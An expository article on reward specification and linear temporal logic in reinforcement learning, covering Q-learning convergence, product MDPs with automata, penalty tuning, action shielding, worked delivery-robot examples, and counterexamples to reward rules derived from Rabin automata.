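# Reward specification and temporal-logic constraints in reinforcement learning: when learning converges to a correct policy

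## Background: rewards, temporal logic and two meanings of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the resulting state of the world and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, it comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run.

A designer normally writes the reward by hand, which is harder than it sounds. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that should carry boxes from place to place without hitting anything. The designer has to decide how many points to award for a delivery, how many to deduct for a collision and when to do each, and the robot's behaviour depends on all of these choices.

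Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express the requirement directly. Computer scientists first used it to specify and verify the behaviour of systems. In the warehouse task, the requirement is to eventually reach the target and always avoid obstacles. Any run of the robot either satisfies or violates this requirement.

When the requirement is separate from the reward, successful training can mean either that the learner has converged, so that more experience no longer changes its behaviour, or that its behaviour satisfies the requirement. An agent can converge quickly on behaviour that violates the requirement, and a good part of the research on temporal logic in reinforcement learning deals with why this happens and how to prevent it.

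### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each possible next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while other policies may also use the history. Following a policy forever produces an infinite sequence of states and actions, called a run.

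To compare policies, the designer attaches a reward to each step and adds the rewards up with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The best policy for this objective has the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

Q-learning finds such a policy without knowing the transition probabilities. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the learner knows the reward r and the next state s′, and it corrects one entry:

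Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

The maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate in the brackets. The greedy policy always picks the action with the largest entry.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1, under these conditions:

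- states and actions are finite, and each pair has its own entry in the table;
- rewards are bounded;
- the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

The third condition is needed because the learner cannot judge an action that it has stopped trying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the last condition as balancing tracking against noise suppression. Steps with an infinite sum can carry an estimate away from any bad starting value, and a finite sum of squares lets the random errors die out. The guarantee also depends on storing the values in a table, as Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other ways of storing them. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost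 Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) reviews several later proofs before giving a nearly self-contained one.

What the table converges to is the unique solution of an equation, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in this form:

Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q*(s′, b) ]

The sum runs over next states s′. The transition probabilities, the reward function R and the discount factor completely determine the solution. Q-learning converges to the best policy for R, even if R omits or misstates a requirement the designer had in mind.

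*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) describes a car with two states, the road and a petrol station. On the road, the car can stay where it is or drive to the station, and from the station it returns to the road. The requirement is to visit the station exactly once. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for each arrival at the station and sets γ = 0.9, the learned value of driving to the station from the road converges to about 5.26, and that of staying to about 4.74. The greedy policy therefore keeps returning to the station forever. With a reward of −1, the car never goes there. Learning converges in both cases, but both policies violate the requirement with certainty.

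### Four requirements in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from simple propositions such as "the agent is at the goal". A labelling function L lists the propositions that are true in each state. An LTL formula is true or false of the whole sequence of labels along a run. The basic temporal operators are X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The formula ψ U φ holds if φ becomes true at some step and ψ holds at every step before that. "Eventually" (F) and "always" (G) can be defined from these operators. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ means that φ never fails.

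Four formulas cover most of what designers ask for:

| Requirement | Formula | Can a finite stretch of the run settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | F goal | It can prove success, never failure |
| Always avoid a hazard | G ¬hazard | It can prove failure, never success |
| Visit A and then B | F (a ∧ F b) | It can prove success, never failure |
| Visit a place again and again | G F a | Neither |

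The order of the operators matters. G F a means that at every moment the agent will visit A again, so it visits A infinitely often. F G a means that from some moment on the agent stays at A. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write the standard pendulum swing-up exercise as F G up, which means that the pendulum eventually stays upright forever.

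When the environment involves chance, the same policy can produce different runs. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run satisfies the formula, and a policy is correct if this probability is the highest that any policy can achieve. That maximum may be below 1. For example, if the only route to the goal crosses a bridge that fails one time in ten, a policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.9 is correct for F goal.

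Satisfaction probability and accumulated reward can rank policies differently. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a slow policy that is certain to make progress once every ten steps with a risky policy that has a 50% chance of making progress at every step and a 50% chance of never making any. For a requirement of the form G F a, the slow policy is better because it has a satisfaction probability of 1, while the risky policy has 0.5. But if the reward is one point each time the policy makes progress, the risky policy is better because it averages 0.5 points per step, while the slow policy averages 0.1.

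### When the current state is not enough

In the car example, a memoryless policy must use the same action probabilities every time the car is on the road. If it always stays, the car never visits the station. If it drives to the station with any fixed probability above zero, the car will eventually visit again and again. Every memoryless policy therefore has a satisfaction probability of 0, while a policy that remembers whether the car has already been to the station can reach 1. The greedy policy of a Q-table is memoryless, so no choice of rewards for the road and station can make it correct.

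Le and colleagues prove a related result for a different objective, the average reward per step over an infinite run. A correct car visits once and then stays on the road forever, so its long-run average is the reward for staying on the road. A car that never visits has the same average. A reward function that makes the correct policy optimal therefore makes the incorrect one optimal too, even when the designer knows every transition probability.

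Tasks with ordered steps pose the same difficulty. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of going to a place t and then returning to the start. At a point halfway along the path, the right direction depends on whether the agent has already been to t, which a reward based only on the current state and action cannot reflect.

Some formulas don't require memory. For F goal or G ¬hazard alone, the agent can choose well using only the current state. Rewards can still misrepresent these formulas for other reasons, such as discounting.

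### From a formula to an automaton

The missing memory is usually small, and an automaton supplies it. An automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the labels of a run one step at a time and changes state accordingly. For "visit A and then B" it needs three states: waiting for A, waiting for B, and done. For the petrol station it also needs three: no visits, one visit, and more than one.

LTL describes infinite runs, which have no end at which the automaton could accept or reject. The usual acceptance rule is therefore the Büchi condition. The designer marks some of the automaton's states or transitions as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run that passes through an accepting one infinitely often. In the petrol-station automaton, the accepting state is "one visit". A run is in that state infinitely often only if it enters and never leaves, which means it visits the station exactly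 once. The automaton for G F a takes an accepting transition each time a is true.

*PlatoLTL* (2026) notes that an automatic construction turns any LTL formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying the formula. Limit-determinism is needed because ordinary deterministic Büchi automata, which have only one possible move for each label, cannot express every LTL formula. The standard example is F G a, for which the automaton would have to recognise the moment after which a never fails again. A limit-deterministic automaton can instead guess that this moment has come. It then behaves deterministically and rejects the run if a fails later. In learning, the guess becomes an extra action that the agent can choose.

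Rabin automata avoid guessing by adding a second list of states, which the run may visit only finitely often, but they can be far larger. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) cites their doubly exponential growth in size as a reason to prefer limit-deterministic automata.

### The product MDP

The last step is to give the learner the automaton's state along with the environment's. In the product MDP, each state is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the original environment and q is the state of the automaton. When the agent acts, s changes with the same probabilities as before and q changes according to the labels. The product has up to |S| × |Q| states, the number of environment states times the number of automaton states, so a large automaton makes learning slower. The program doesn't have to build the whole product in advance.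 *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) points out that the program can instead update q from the labels it observes at each step.

In the car example, "on the road, no visits yet" and "on the road, one visit made" are now different states with separate entries in the Q-table. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step the automaton spends in its "one visit" state, again with γ = 0.9. On the road before any visit, driving to the station is worth 10 and staying is worth 9. After one visit, staying is worth 10 and driving there again is worth 0. The same Q-learning algorithm that failed before now converges to the correct policy of visiting the station once and then staying away.

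This policy is memoryless in the product, but it appears to have memory to an observer who sees only the road and the station. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) states more generally that a memoryless policy that maximises the probability of meeting the Büchi condition in the product yields a finite-memory policy that maximises the satisfaction probability in the original MDP.

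An end component of the product is a group of states, with a choice of actions, in which the agent can remain forever while still being able to get from any state to any other. It is accepting if every run that settles in it meets the acceptance condition. Hahn and colleagues use the fact that the highest satisfaction probability equals the highest probability of ending up in an accepting end component. This turns a requirement about infinite behaviour into a problem of reaching a certain region. For the car, that region is a single state, on the road after one visit, with the action of staying.

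*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) still describes going from formula to automaton to product as the standard approach. This approach leaves open which rewards to put on the product. An obvious choice worked in the car example. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) observe that the rewards in published methods often capture acceptance only roughly, and that the theoretical guarantees vary from method to method.

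### Convergence, the limit policy and the number of samples

Claims that a method "learns to satisfy" a formula often conflate whether learning converges, which policy it converges to, and how much experience it needs.

In 2021 Alur and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to converge to the highest satisfaction probability for every LTL formula. Le and colleagues supplied one in 2024. It estimates a model of the environment and translates the formula into average rewards that depend on a finite memory. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) proves convergence for a form of Q-learning that needs no model or discount factor and directly learns the probability of reaching a target. In place of the discount, the proof uses the expected time until a run ends, so it applies only where the agent cannot put off the end forever. Other environments need a preliminary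 step that collapses each region where the agent could stay forever into a single state. Watkins and Dayan had sketched a similar argument in 1992 for undiscounted problems in which the agent is certain to be trapped in a goal state eventually.

Chang and Bansal stress that their convergence guarantee covers the greedy policy read off the table. An agent that keeps exploring at a fixed rate never stops taking random actions, so it may still enter a hazard now and then even if the greedy policy never does.

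The policy the learner reaches depends on how the formula is translated into a reward. Alur and colleagues call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula. Some translations are optimality-preserving only when a parameter, such as the discount factor, is close enough to 1, and how close depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. A user can then run an algorithm that is proven to converge and still not know whether the policy it converges to is correct.

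Convergence in the limit does not bound the number of samples needed either. Chang and Bansal tested two versions of their algorithm with the same guarantee. One updates the table after every step, and the other makes the updates in reverse order at the end of each episode. On a benchmark whose goal lies 76 steps from the start, the step-by-step version still had the largest possible error, 1.0, after 280 million samples, while the reverse version had the exact answer within 215. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is stronger and would bound the number of samples in advance, but for formulas such as F goal, no algorithm can offer one without further assumptions about the environment.

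### Correct relative to a formula and its labels

A satisfaction probability of 1 is only as good as the formula and the labels behind it, and either can be wrong.

A formula can easily permit behavior its designer did not intend. F (a ∧ F b) allows the agent to visit B before A, provided that it comes back to B later. A designer who wants no early visit to B has to write (¬b U a) ∧ F b. Similarly, a delivery robot can satisfy G ¬hazard by never leaving its dock, even though it then makes no deliveries. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar (2026) says that coarse and under-specified formulas often limit the practical use of the approach.

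Yang and colleagues describe the labelling function as a classifier that maps each state to true or false for every proposition. Papers in the field commonly take this function as given, and *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) lists a known labelling function among its assumptions. On a real robot, the labels come from cameras and other sensors. If the vision system does not recognise a wet floor as a hazard, the automaton does not register a violation, and a policy that crosses the wet floor counts as correct.

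## A worked example: plain Q-learning and three ways to constrain it

This section uses a made-up example of a delivery robot, with numbers small enough to check by hand. The warehouse floor is divided into cells, and at each step the robot can drive to one of the four neighbouring cells or wait. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. Two routes lead from the start to the goal. The short route takes three actions, the second of which takes the robot into a wet cell. The dry route takes seven. The specification is F goal ∧ G ¬wet, or "reach the goal and never enter a wet cell".

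A reward that arrives on the nth action is worth γⁿ⁻¹ at the start. The short route is therefore worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the dry route 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531. Q-learning converges to the short route, which has a satisfaction probability of 0. The correct policy takes the dry route and has a satisfaction probability of 1.

The robot also learns the wrong policy sooner. Suppose every entry in the Q-table starts at 0 and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old entry. On the robot's first pass along the short route, only the entry for the last action changes, from 0 to 1. On the second pass the entry for the middle action becomes 0.9, and on the third the entry for the first action becomes 0.81. On the dry route, the entry for the first action stays at 0 until the seventh pass. A designer who watched only the reward would see fast, stable learning and no sign that the policy was wrong.

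### Penalising the wet cell

The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty c whenever the robot enters a wet cell. The short route enters one on the second action, so it is now worth 0.81 − 0.9c. The dry route is better when c is greater than (0.81 − 0.531) / 0.9, or about 0.31.

That threshold depends on the floor plan. If the dry route takes 20 actions, it is worth 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135, and c must exceed about 0.75. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot would stay dry in the first warehouse but go through the water in the second, although the specification is the same in both.

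A very large penalty, chosen to avoid the calculation, can be stricter than the designer wants when chance is involved. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) cites a result that, in ordinary reward maximisation, a large enough penalty gives the same solutions as a hard safety constraint. Suppose the seven-action dry route carries a 5% chance of touching water on the fourth action, after which the robot drives on to the goal. With c = 25, the route is worth 0.531 − 0.05 × 25 × 0.9³ ≈ −0.38. Waiting at the start forever is worth 0, so the learner converges to a policy of never leaving. That policy never satisfies the specification, whereas trying the dry route would satisfy it 95% of the time.

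In this version of the example, c must be between about 0.32 and 14.6. Below that range the robot takes the short route, and above it the robot stays at the start. The range is wide, but a designer who doesn't know the route lengths or the chance of a splash can't calculate either end.

In other environments the range is empty. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that chooses between two actions. The direct action passes through a bad state for one step and then leads to the goal. The slippery action usually leads to the goal without touching a bad state, but with probability p it traps the agent in a bad state forever. An agent that wants to reach the goal cleanly should always choose the slippery action, since the direct one never succeeds. With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty above 0.16 for each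 step in a bad state produces this choice when p = 0.1, but no penalty produces it when p = 0.3. The penalty applies at every step the agent is stuck, so a 30% chance of being stuck forever carries a larger expected discounted penalty than one certain visit, and raising the penalty widens the gap.

Littman and colleagues solve this with a single bit of memory that records whether the agent has already encountered a bad state, so the penalty applies only the first time. At p = 0.3, any penalty above about 0.34 now leads the agent to choose the slippery action.

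### How large a penalty has to be

Some researchers have derived penalties that are large enough by construction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent pays c at every step forever. Suppose that an unsafe action leads into the trap within H steps, and that rewards elsewhere lie between r_min and r_max. At best, the agent collects r_max for H steps and then pays c forever. At worst, an agent that stays safe collects r_min forever. Staying safe is therefore always better if

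c > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 1.9 for H = 10 and about 193 for H = 50. The penalty has to grow quickly with the delay because discounting shrinks its effect on the decision that led to the trap.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks without discounting in which both goals and unsafe states end the episode. They prove that the best policy minimises the chance of an unsafe ending if the reward for such an ending is below both R_min and

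(R_min − R_max) · D / C

Here R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. D is the environment's diameter, the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends. C is its controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. C is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as the ending depends more on chance. Larger and more random environments therefore need larger penalties.

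Calculating D and C exactly would require knowing every policy's outcomes, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the learner estimate the penalty from the lowest and highest values it has seen so far. They tested this with Q-learning on a small grid containing lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed convergence. The estimated penalty kept failures low without slowing convergence much, and it grew when they made the grid more random.

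But their setting excludes the delivery robot's failure, because they assume that a policy that never finishes is infinitely bad. An agent in their setting can't escape a large penalty by waiting, while the delivery robot can, because waiting carries no penalty for it.

### Rewards and penalties tuned by hand

Designers seldom calculate any of this. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

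In the same paper, Booth and colleagues tested how well this works by asking thirty experts to write rewards for a simple grid. The agent has to stay sated for as many steps as possible, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. For 53% of the experts, the best policy for their reward departed significantly from the task. Booth and colleagues trace some of these errors to a misunderstanding of what a reward does. The experts tended to score how good each situation was, while the algorithm maximises the sum of the scores over time.

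Feedback can help people tune a reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Six of them saw a score for how well their reward agreed with an expert's preferences between pairs of runs, and agents trained on their rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of trials. The five who worked without the score adjusted the weights about 50 times each, but their agents touched down on the pad in only 20% of trials. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few participants, but without the score, 50 rounds of adjustment by people with advanced degrees did not reliably produce a reward that led agents to land on the pad.

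Penalties become harder to tune as the number of requirements grows. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker alone, several weights worked. With the marker and the lava, 2 of the 49 combinations gave an agent that met both requirements and still performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. The agents ignored the requirements when the weights were too low and neglected the goal when they were too high.

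Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, found a similar pattern in simulated motorway driving. They tried 50 random weightings of the penalties for unnecessary lane changes and for failing to keep right. The resulting cars either drove fast and committed many violations or drove slowly and committed few.

A weighting that works in one task may fail in another. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that the same coefficients led to drastically different behaviour in different simulated robots, because the right size depends on how much reward the agent can earn. That amount also changes during training. The agent earns little at first, so a large penalty can outweigh the reward. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the agent may then adopt an unnecessarily cautious policy and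 explore more slowly. *CSPO* (2026) still lists large, problem-dependent coefficients and overly conservative behaviour as drawbacks of penalty methods.

The closest published match to the robot in the puddle comes from self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine published reward functions to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. For each function, Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which driving becomes no better than staying parked. Even under the most cautious function, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, where real-world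 safety standards don't apply. They also acknowledge that if the collision penalty is too large, a car that still drives badly may learn not to move at all, like the delivery robot with c = 25.

Language models now write reward functions, and policies trained on these often score higher than policies trained on human-written ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward, trains a policy on it and revises the reward. On a benchmark of simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 policies learned for walking and crawling scored more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the only raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written program that hopped facing backwards scored about as high, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not just the training. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching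 a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Rewarding only a dry arrival

The designer can replace the penalty for entering water with a reward of 1 that the robot receives only if it reaches the goal without having entered a wet cell. A reward that depends only on the current cell can't express this, because the goal cell is the same whichever route the robot took. The learner therefore works on the product MDP, which pairs each cell with one of two automaton states, "no violation" or "violated".

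The short route is now worth 0, because the robot can't earn a reward after entering the water. The dry route is still worth 0.531, and Q-learning converges to it. If the dry route has the 5% chance of a splash, it is worth 0.95 × 0.531 ≈ 0.505, which is still better than waiting. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, and the same reward gives the correct policy whether the dry route takes 7 actions or 20. Discounting can still cause errors in other layouts. For example, a three-action route that stayed dry only 70% of the time would be worth 0.567, more than a seven-action route that always stayed dry.

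The designer has to supply the formula and a sensor that detects when the robot enters water, but not a map. On a floor of 100 cells with five actions, the plain table has 500 entries and the product table has 1,000. In this task, every entry after a violation is 0, so a program can replace that half of the table with a single failed state or end the episode. This doesn't work for tasks with several stages, because the robot still has something to do in each stage.

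Adding the automaton's state can also help when the designer keeps a penalty. Quint and colleagues trained simulated robots to avoid hazards, using an algorithm that adjusts the penalty during training. In some runs they also gave the robot the state of an automaton that tracked the robot's distance from the nearest hazard. Robots with this information had fewer violations in 9 of 12 tasks and earned more reward in 7. In several tasks, the added safety came with lower reward.

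### Removing forbidden actions

The third approach keeps the reward unchanged and removes every action that leads into a wet cell. Only the dry route remains, so the robot stays dry even while learning.

The program has to remove these actions from the learning rule as well as from the final policy. Suppose it learns an ordinary Q-table and blocks forbidden actions only afterwards. The first step of the short route is still allowed and still has the value 0.81, so the robot takes it and arrives at the edge of the puddle. There the table gives 0.9 for entering the water, 0.81 for waiting and 0.729 for turning back. Entering the water is blocked, so the robot waits at the edge forever and never reaches the goal.

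Kalweit and colleagues avoid this by changing one term of the Q-learning update. The maximum over next actions b now includes only those that are allowed in s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over allowed b of Q(s′, b) ]

For the delivery robot, the blocked route then loses its value all the way back to the start. In the paper's small example, ordinary Q-learning takes an unsafe path with a return of 3. Blocking actions only at the end gives a safe path with a return of 1, while the changed update finds the best safe path, with a return of 2. In the driving simulation, the car that blocked actions only at the end never changed lanes, and only the car with the changed update satisfied every rule at every step.

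The changed update can also reduce the number of samples needed. Kalweit and colleagues compared it with Q-learning that used an infinitely large penalty for unsafe states. The changed update needed 25% fewer samples when the environment had one distracting branch and up to 90% fewer when it had ten, because the learner did not have to discover that each branch was bad.

In return, the designer must know which actions are dangerous before the robot tries them. Quint and colleagues' method checks the chosen action against the automaton and switches to the next best action if it would cause a violation. This guarantees safety only if some safe action is always available. Otherwise, the program has to know how the environment will respond several steps ahead. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) starts from a model of the environment's possible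 responses. Before learning begins, it computes which actions are compatible with the formula whatever the environment does, and removes the others. Programs that restrict actions in this way are often called shields.

If the dry route has a 5% risk of a splash, a program that removes every action that might touch water will remove the only acceptable way to the goal. The designer then has to decide how much risk to allow.

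When there is no such risk, removing actions and rewarding only a dry arrival lead to the same policy. *RECREG* (2026) proves this more generally. If all rewards in a product MDP are non-negative and unsafe actions have value 0, the Q-function is the same as for an agent restricted to the permitted actions. The learner also needs a tie-breaking rule, because a safe action may have value 0 too.

The following table compares the approaches for the 100-cell floor with one wet cell.

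| Approach | What the designer must know | Entries in the table | Does the robot enter water while learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A suitable size for c | 500 | Yes |
| Reward only for a dry arrival | The formula, and when the robot is in water | 1,000, or about 500 with a single failed state | Yes |
| Forbidden actions removed | Which actions lead into water, in advance | Just under 500 | No |

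With a learning rate of 1 and a Q-table that starts at zero, all of these approaches still need seven passes along the dry route before its value reaches the start. They differ in how much time the robot spends on the short route first.

### A corridor that requires memory

The water requirement is simple because one visit satisfies it. The automaton's state is harder to omit when a task has ordered steps. In a second constructed example, a corridor has three places in a row, A–S–B. The robot starts at S and has to visit A and then B, which is written F (a ∧ F b). From S it can go left or right, and from either end it can only return to S.

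The robot should go left to A, return to S, then go right. This requires two different actions at S, but a plain Q-table has only one greedy action there. If that action is left, the robot moves between S and A forever, and if it is right, the robot never visits A. As with the car and the petrol station, no choice of rewards can fix this. Removing actions can't fix it either, because the robot needs both directions.

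Adding the automaton's state to the table gives S two rows, one for "waiting for A" and one for "waiting for B". With a reward of 1 for completing the task and γ = 0.9, Q-learning converges to these values:

| Robot at S | Left | Right | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | 0.81 | 0.656 | Left |
| Waiting for B | 0.81 | 1 | Right |

Going right too early is worth 0.656 because the robot then needs five actions instead of three. Some combinations, such as being at A while still waiting for A, never occur, so the table uses six entries, compared with four in the plain table.

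A robot without memory could also toss a coin at S. It would complete F (a ∧ F b) with probability 1, but would take seven actions on average instead of three. If the specification also forbids visiting B before A, the coin-tossing robot satisfies it with probability only 0.5, while a robot using the table with the automaton's state still satisfies it with probability 1.

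## Rewards taken from a Rabin automaton that favour the wrong policy

For the car and the corridor, a designer could choose the reward on the product MDP by looking at the task. A general method needs a rule that derives the reward from the automaton for any formula. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) proposed the first such rule for learners that don't know the transition probabilities, in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. In 2018, Hahn and colleagues published two small environments in which a learner that maximises the rewards from this rule settles on the wrong policy, and a different rule that avoids the problem.

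### Rewards from Rabin pairs

Every LTL formula can be translated into a deterministic Rabin automaton, in which the current state and input determine the next state. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (G, B), where G is a set of good states and B is a set of bad ones. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. Some versions mark transitions instead of states, which makes no difference here.

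A Rabin automaton for F G a needs only one pair. The automaton is in its good state when a is true and in its bad state when a is false, so it accepts a run if a is false only finitely often. The usual automaton for F G a ∨ F G c has two pairs, one for each way of satisfying the formula.

Sadigh and colleagues turn each pair into a reward function on the product MDP. The agent receives a positive reward in a good state, a negative reward in a bad state and 0 everywhere else. An automaton with three pairs gives three reward functions, and the designer runs the learning algorithm once for each. The designer then checks each policy by using a standard graph algorithm to find and inspect the groups of states in which a run can end up forever.

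The paper's main theorem states that if some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, then for at least one of the pairs, any algorithm that maximises the reward will find such a policy, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. The high discount factor is supposed to make the agent keep visiting good states forever, and the large penalty to make it stop visiting bad ones. For formulas that no policy can satisfy with certainty, Sadigh and colleagues only conjectured that suitable rewards would lead to the highest satisfaction probability.

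They tried the method on a 5×5 grid, where the agent had to visit A and B repeatedly and never enter C. Each action had a 40% chance of moving the agent to each of two neighbouring cells and a 20% chance of leaving it in place. The product had 150 states, the rewards were 500 and −500, and γ was 0.98. After 600 trials of 200 random actions, the learner converged to a satisfying policy. They also trained a controller for two sets of traffic lights, with a product of 11,840 states, and it often satisfied its formula in simulation. Both automata had only one pair, so the experiments could not show the problem that arises with two pairs.

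### A grid with two goals

Hahn and colleagues' first counterexample is a 2×2 grid. The agent starts in one corner. One goal is in the same row as the start, the other goal is in the same column, and the cell diagonally opposite is bad. In every cell the agent can rest, which leaves it where it is, or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The specification is

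(F G row-goal ∨ F G column-goal) ∧ G ¬bad

The correct policy is to go once and then rest. The first move always ends in one of the goals, so this policy satisfies the formula with certainty.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for each goal. The reward function for the row goal gives the agent a positive reward for each step in the row goal and a penalty for each step in the column goal. If the agent lands in the column goal and rests, it receives the penalty forever. If it goes instead, it may return to the start and get another chance at the row goal. It may also land in the bad cell, where at worst it receives the same penalty forever. Going is therefore better under this reward function, even though resting would have satisfied the formula.

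Let x be the probability that the agent ends up in the row goal. It gets there directly with probability p. With probability 1 − p it lands in the column goal, from which it returns to the start with probability 1 − p. So

x = p + (1 − p)² · x, which gives x = 1 / (2 − p)

The reward function for the column goal has the same flaw with p and 1 − p swapped, and its policy satisfies the formula with probability 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.5 both policies satisfy the formula two-thirds of the time. At p = 0.9 the column policy satisfies it with probability of about 0.53, compared with about 0.91 for the other policy. Changing the size of the reward or penalty doesn't help, because staying in the "wrong" goal is never better than leaving it.

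The designer's final check would show that neither policy is certain to satisfy the formula. But someone who trusted the theorem would then conclude that no policy is certain to satisfy it.

The error is in a step that Sadigh and colleagues left out of their proof because they thought it followed from their definition. They assumed that a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty must do so through the same pair in every run. The definition allows different runs to use different pairs, as the runs of the correct policy do here. The agent cannot know which pair it will need until it has made its first move.

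### Frequent reward with a risk of failure

The second counterexample has only one Rabin pair. Its formula is G ¬b ∧ G F g, or "never enter b, and visit g again and again". At the start, the agent can choose a safe action or a risky one. After the safe action, it visits g every other step forever. The risky action lets it be in g at every step with probability p, but takes it to b, violating the formula, with probability 1 − p.

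A deterministic Büchi automaton can represent this formula. Treated as a Rabin automaton, it has a single pair with an empty bad set, so the rule gives a reward of 1 for each visit to g and no penalties. The safe policy averages 0.5 per step and the risky policy averages p. When p = 0.9, the risky policy gets almost twice as much reward, although it violates the formula in one run out of ten. Following the theorem and moving the discount factor closer to 1 doesn't change this, because a discounted learner then ranks policies by average reward.

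As in the earlier comparison of a slow policy and a risky one, the reward is misleading because extra visits to g in the successful runs make up for the runs that fail. The proof doesn't account for this because it compares policies from the states where a failed run ends up and assumes that a correct policy could still succeed from there, but no policy can succeed after a visit to b.

A designer could use an equivalent automaton and mark the failed state as bad, so that the agent receives a penalty c at every step after entering b. The safe policy then has the higher average if c exceeds (p − 0.5) / (1 − p). This threshold is 4 for p = 0.9 and 49 for p = 0.99, so the designer again needs a penalty whose size depends on an unknown probability.

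Average rewards cause less trouble when the agent can get from any state to any other. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) prove convergence for such environments in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. They consider formulas, such as G F g, that the agent can still satisfy after any finite sequence of steps. In their experiments, where the agent learned from one continuing run, average rewards worked better than methods based on discounting.

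### Why different numbers cannot repair the rule

*An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) proves that there is no general way to choose rewards for Rabin automata that avoids this problem if the reward depends only on the automaton's states and transitions and the learner maximises a discounted sum or an average.

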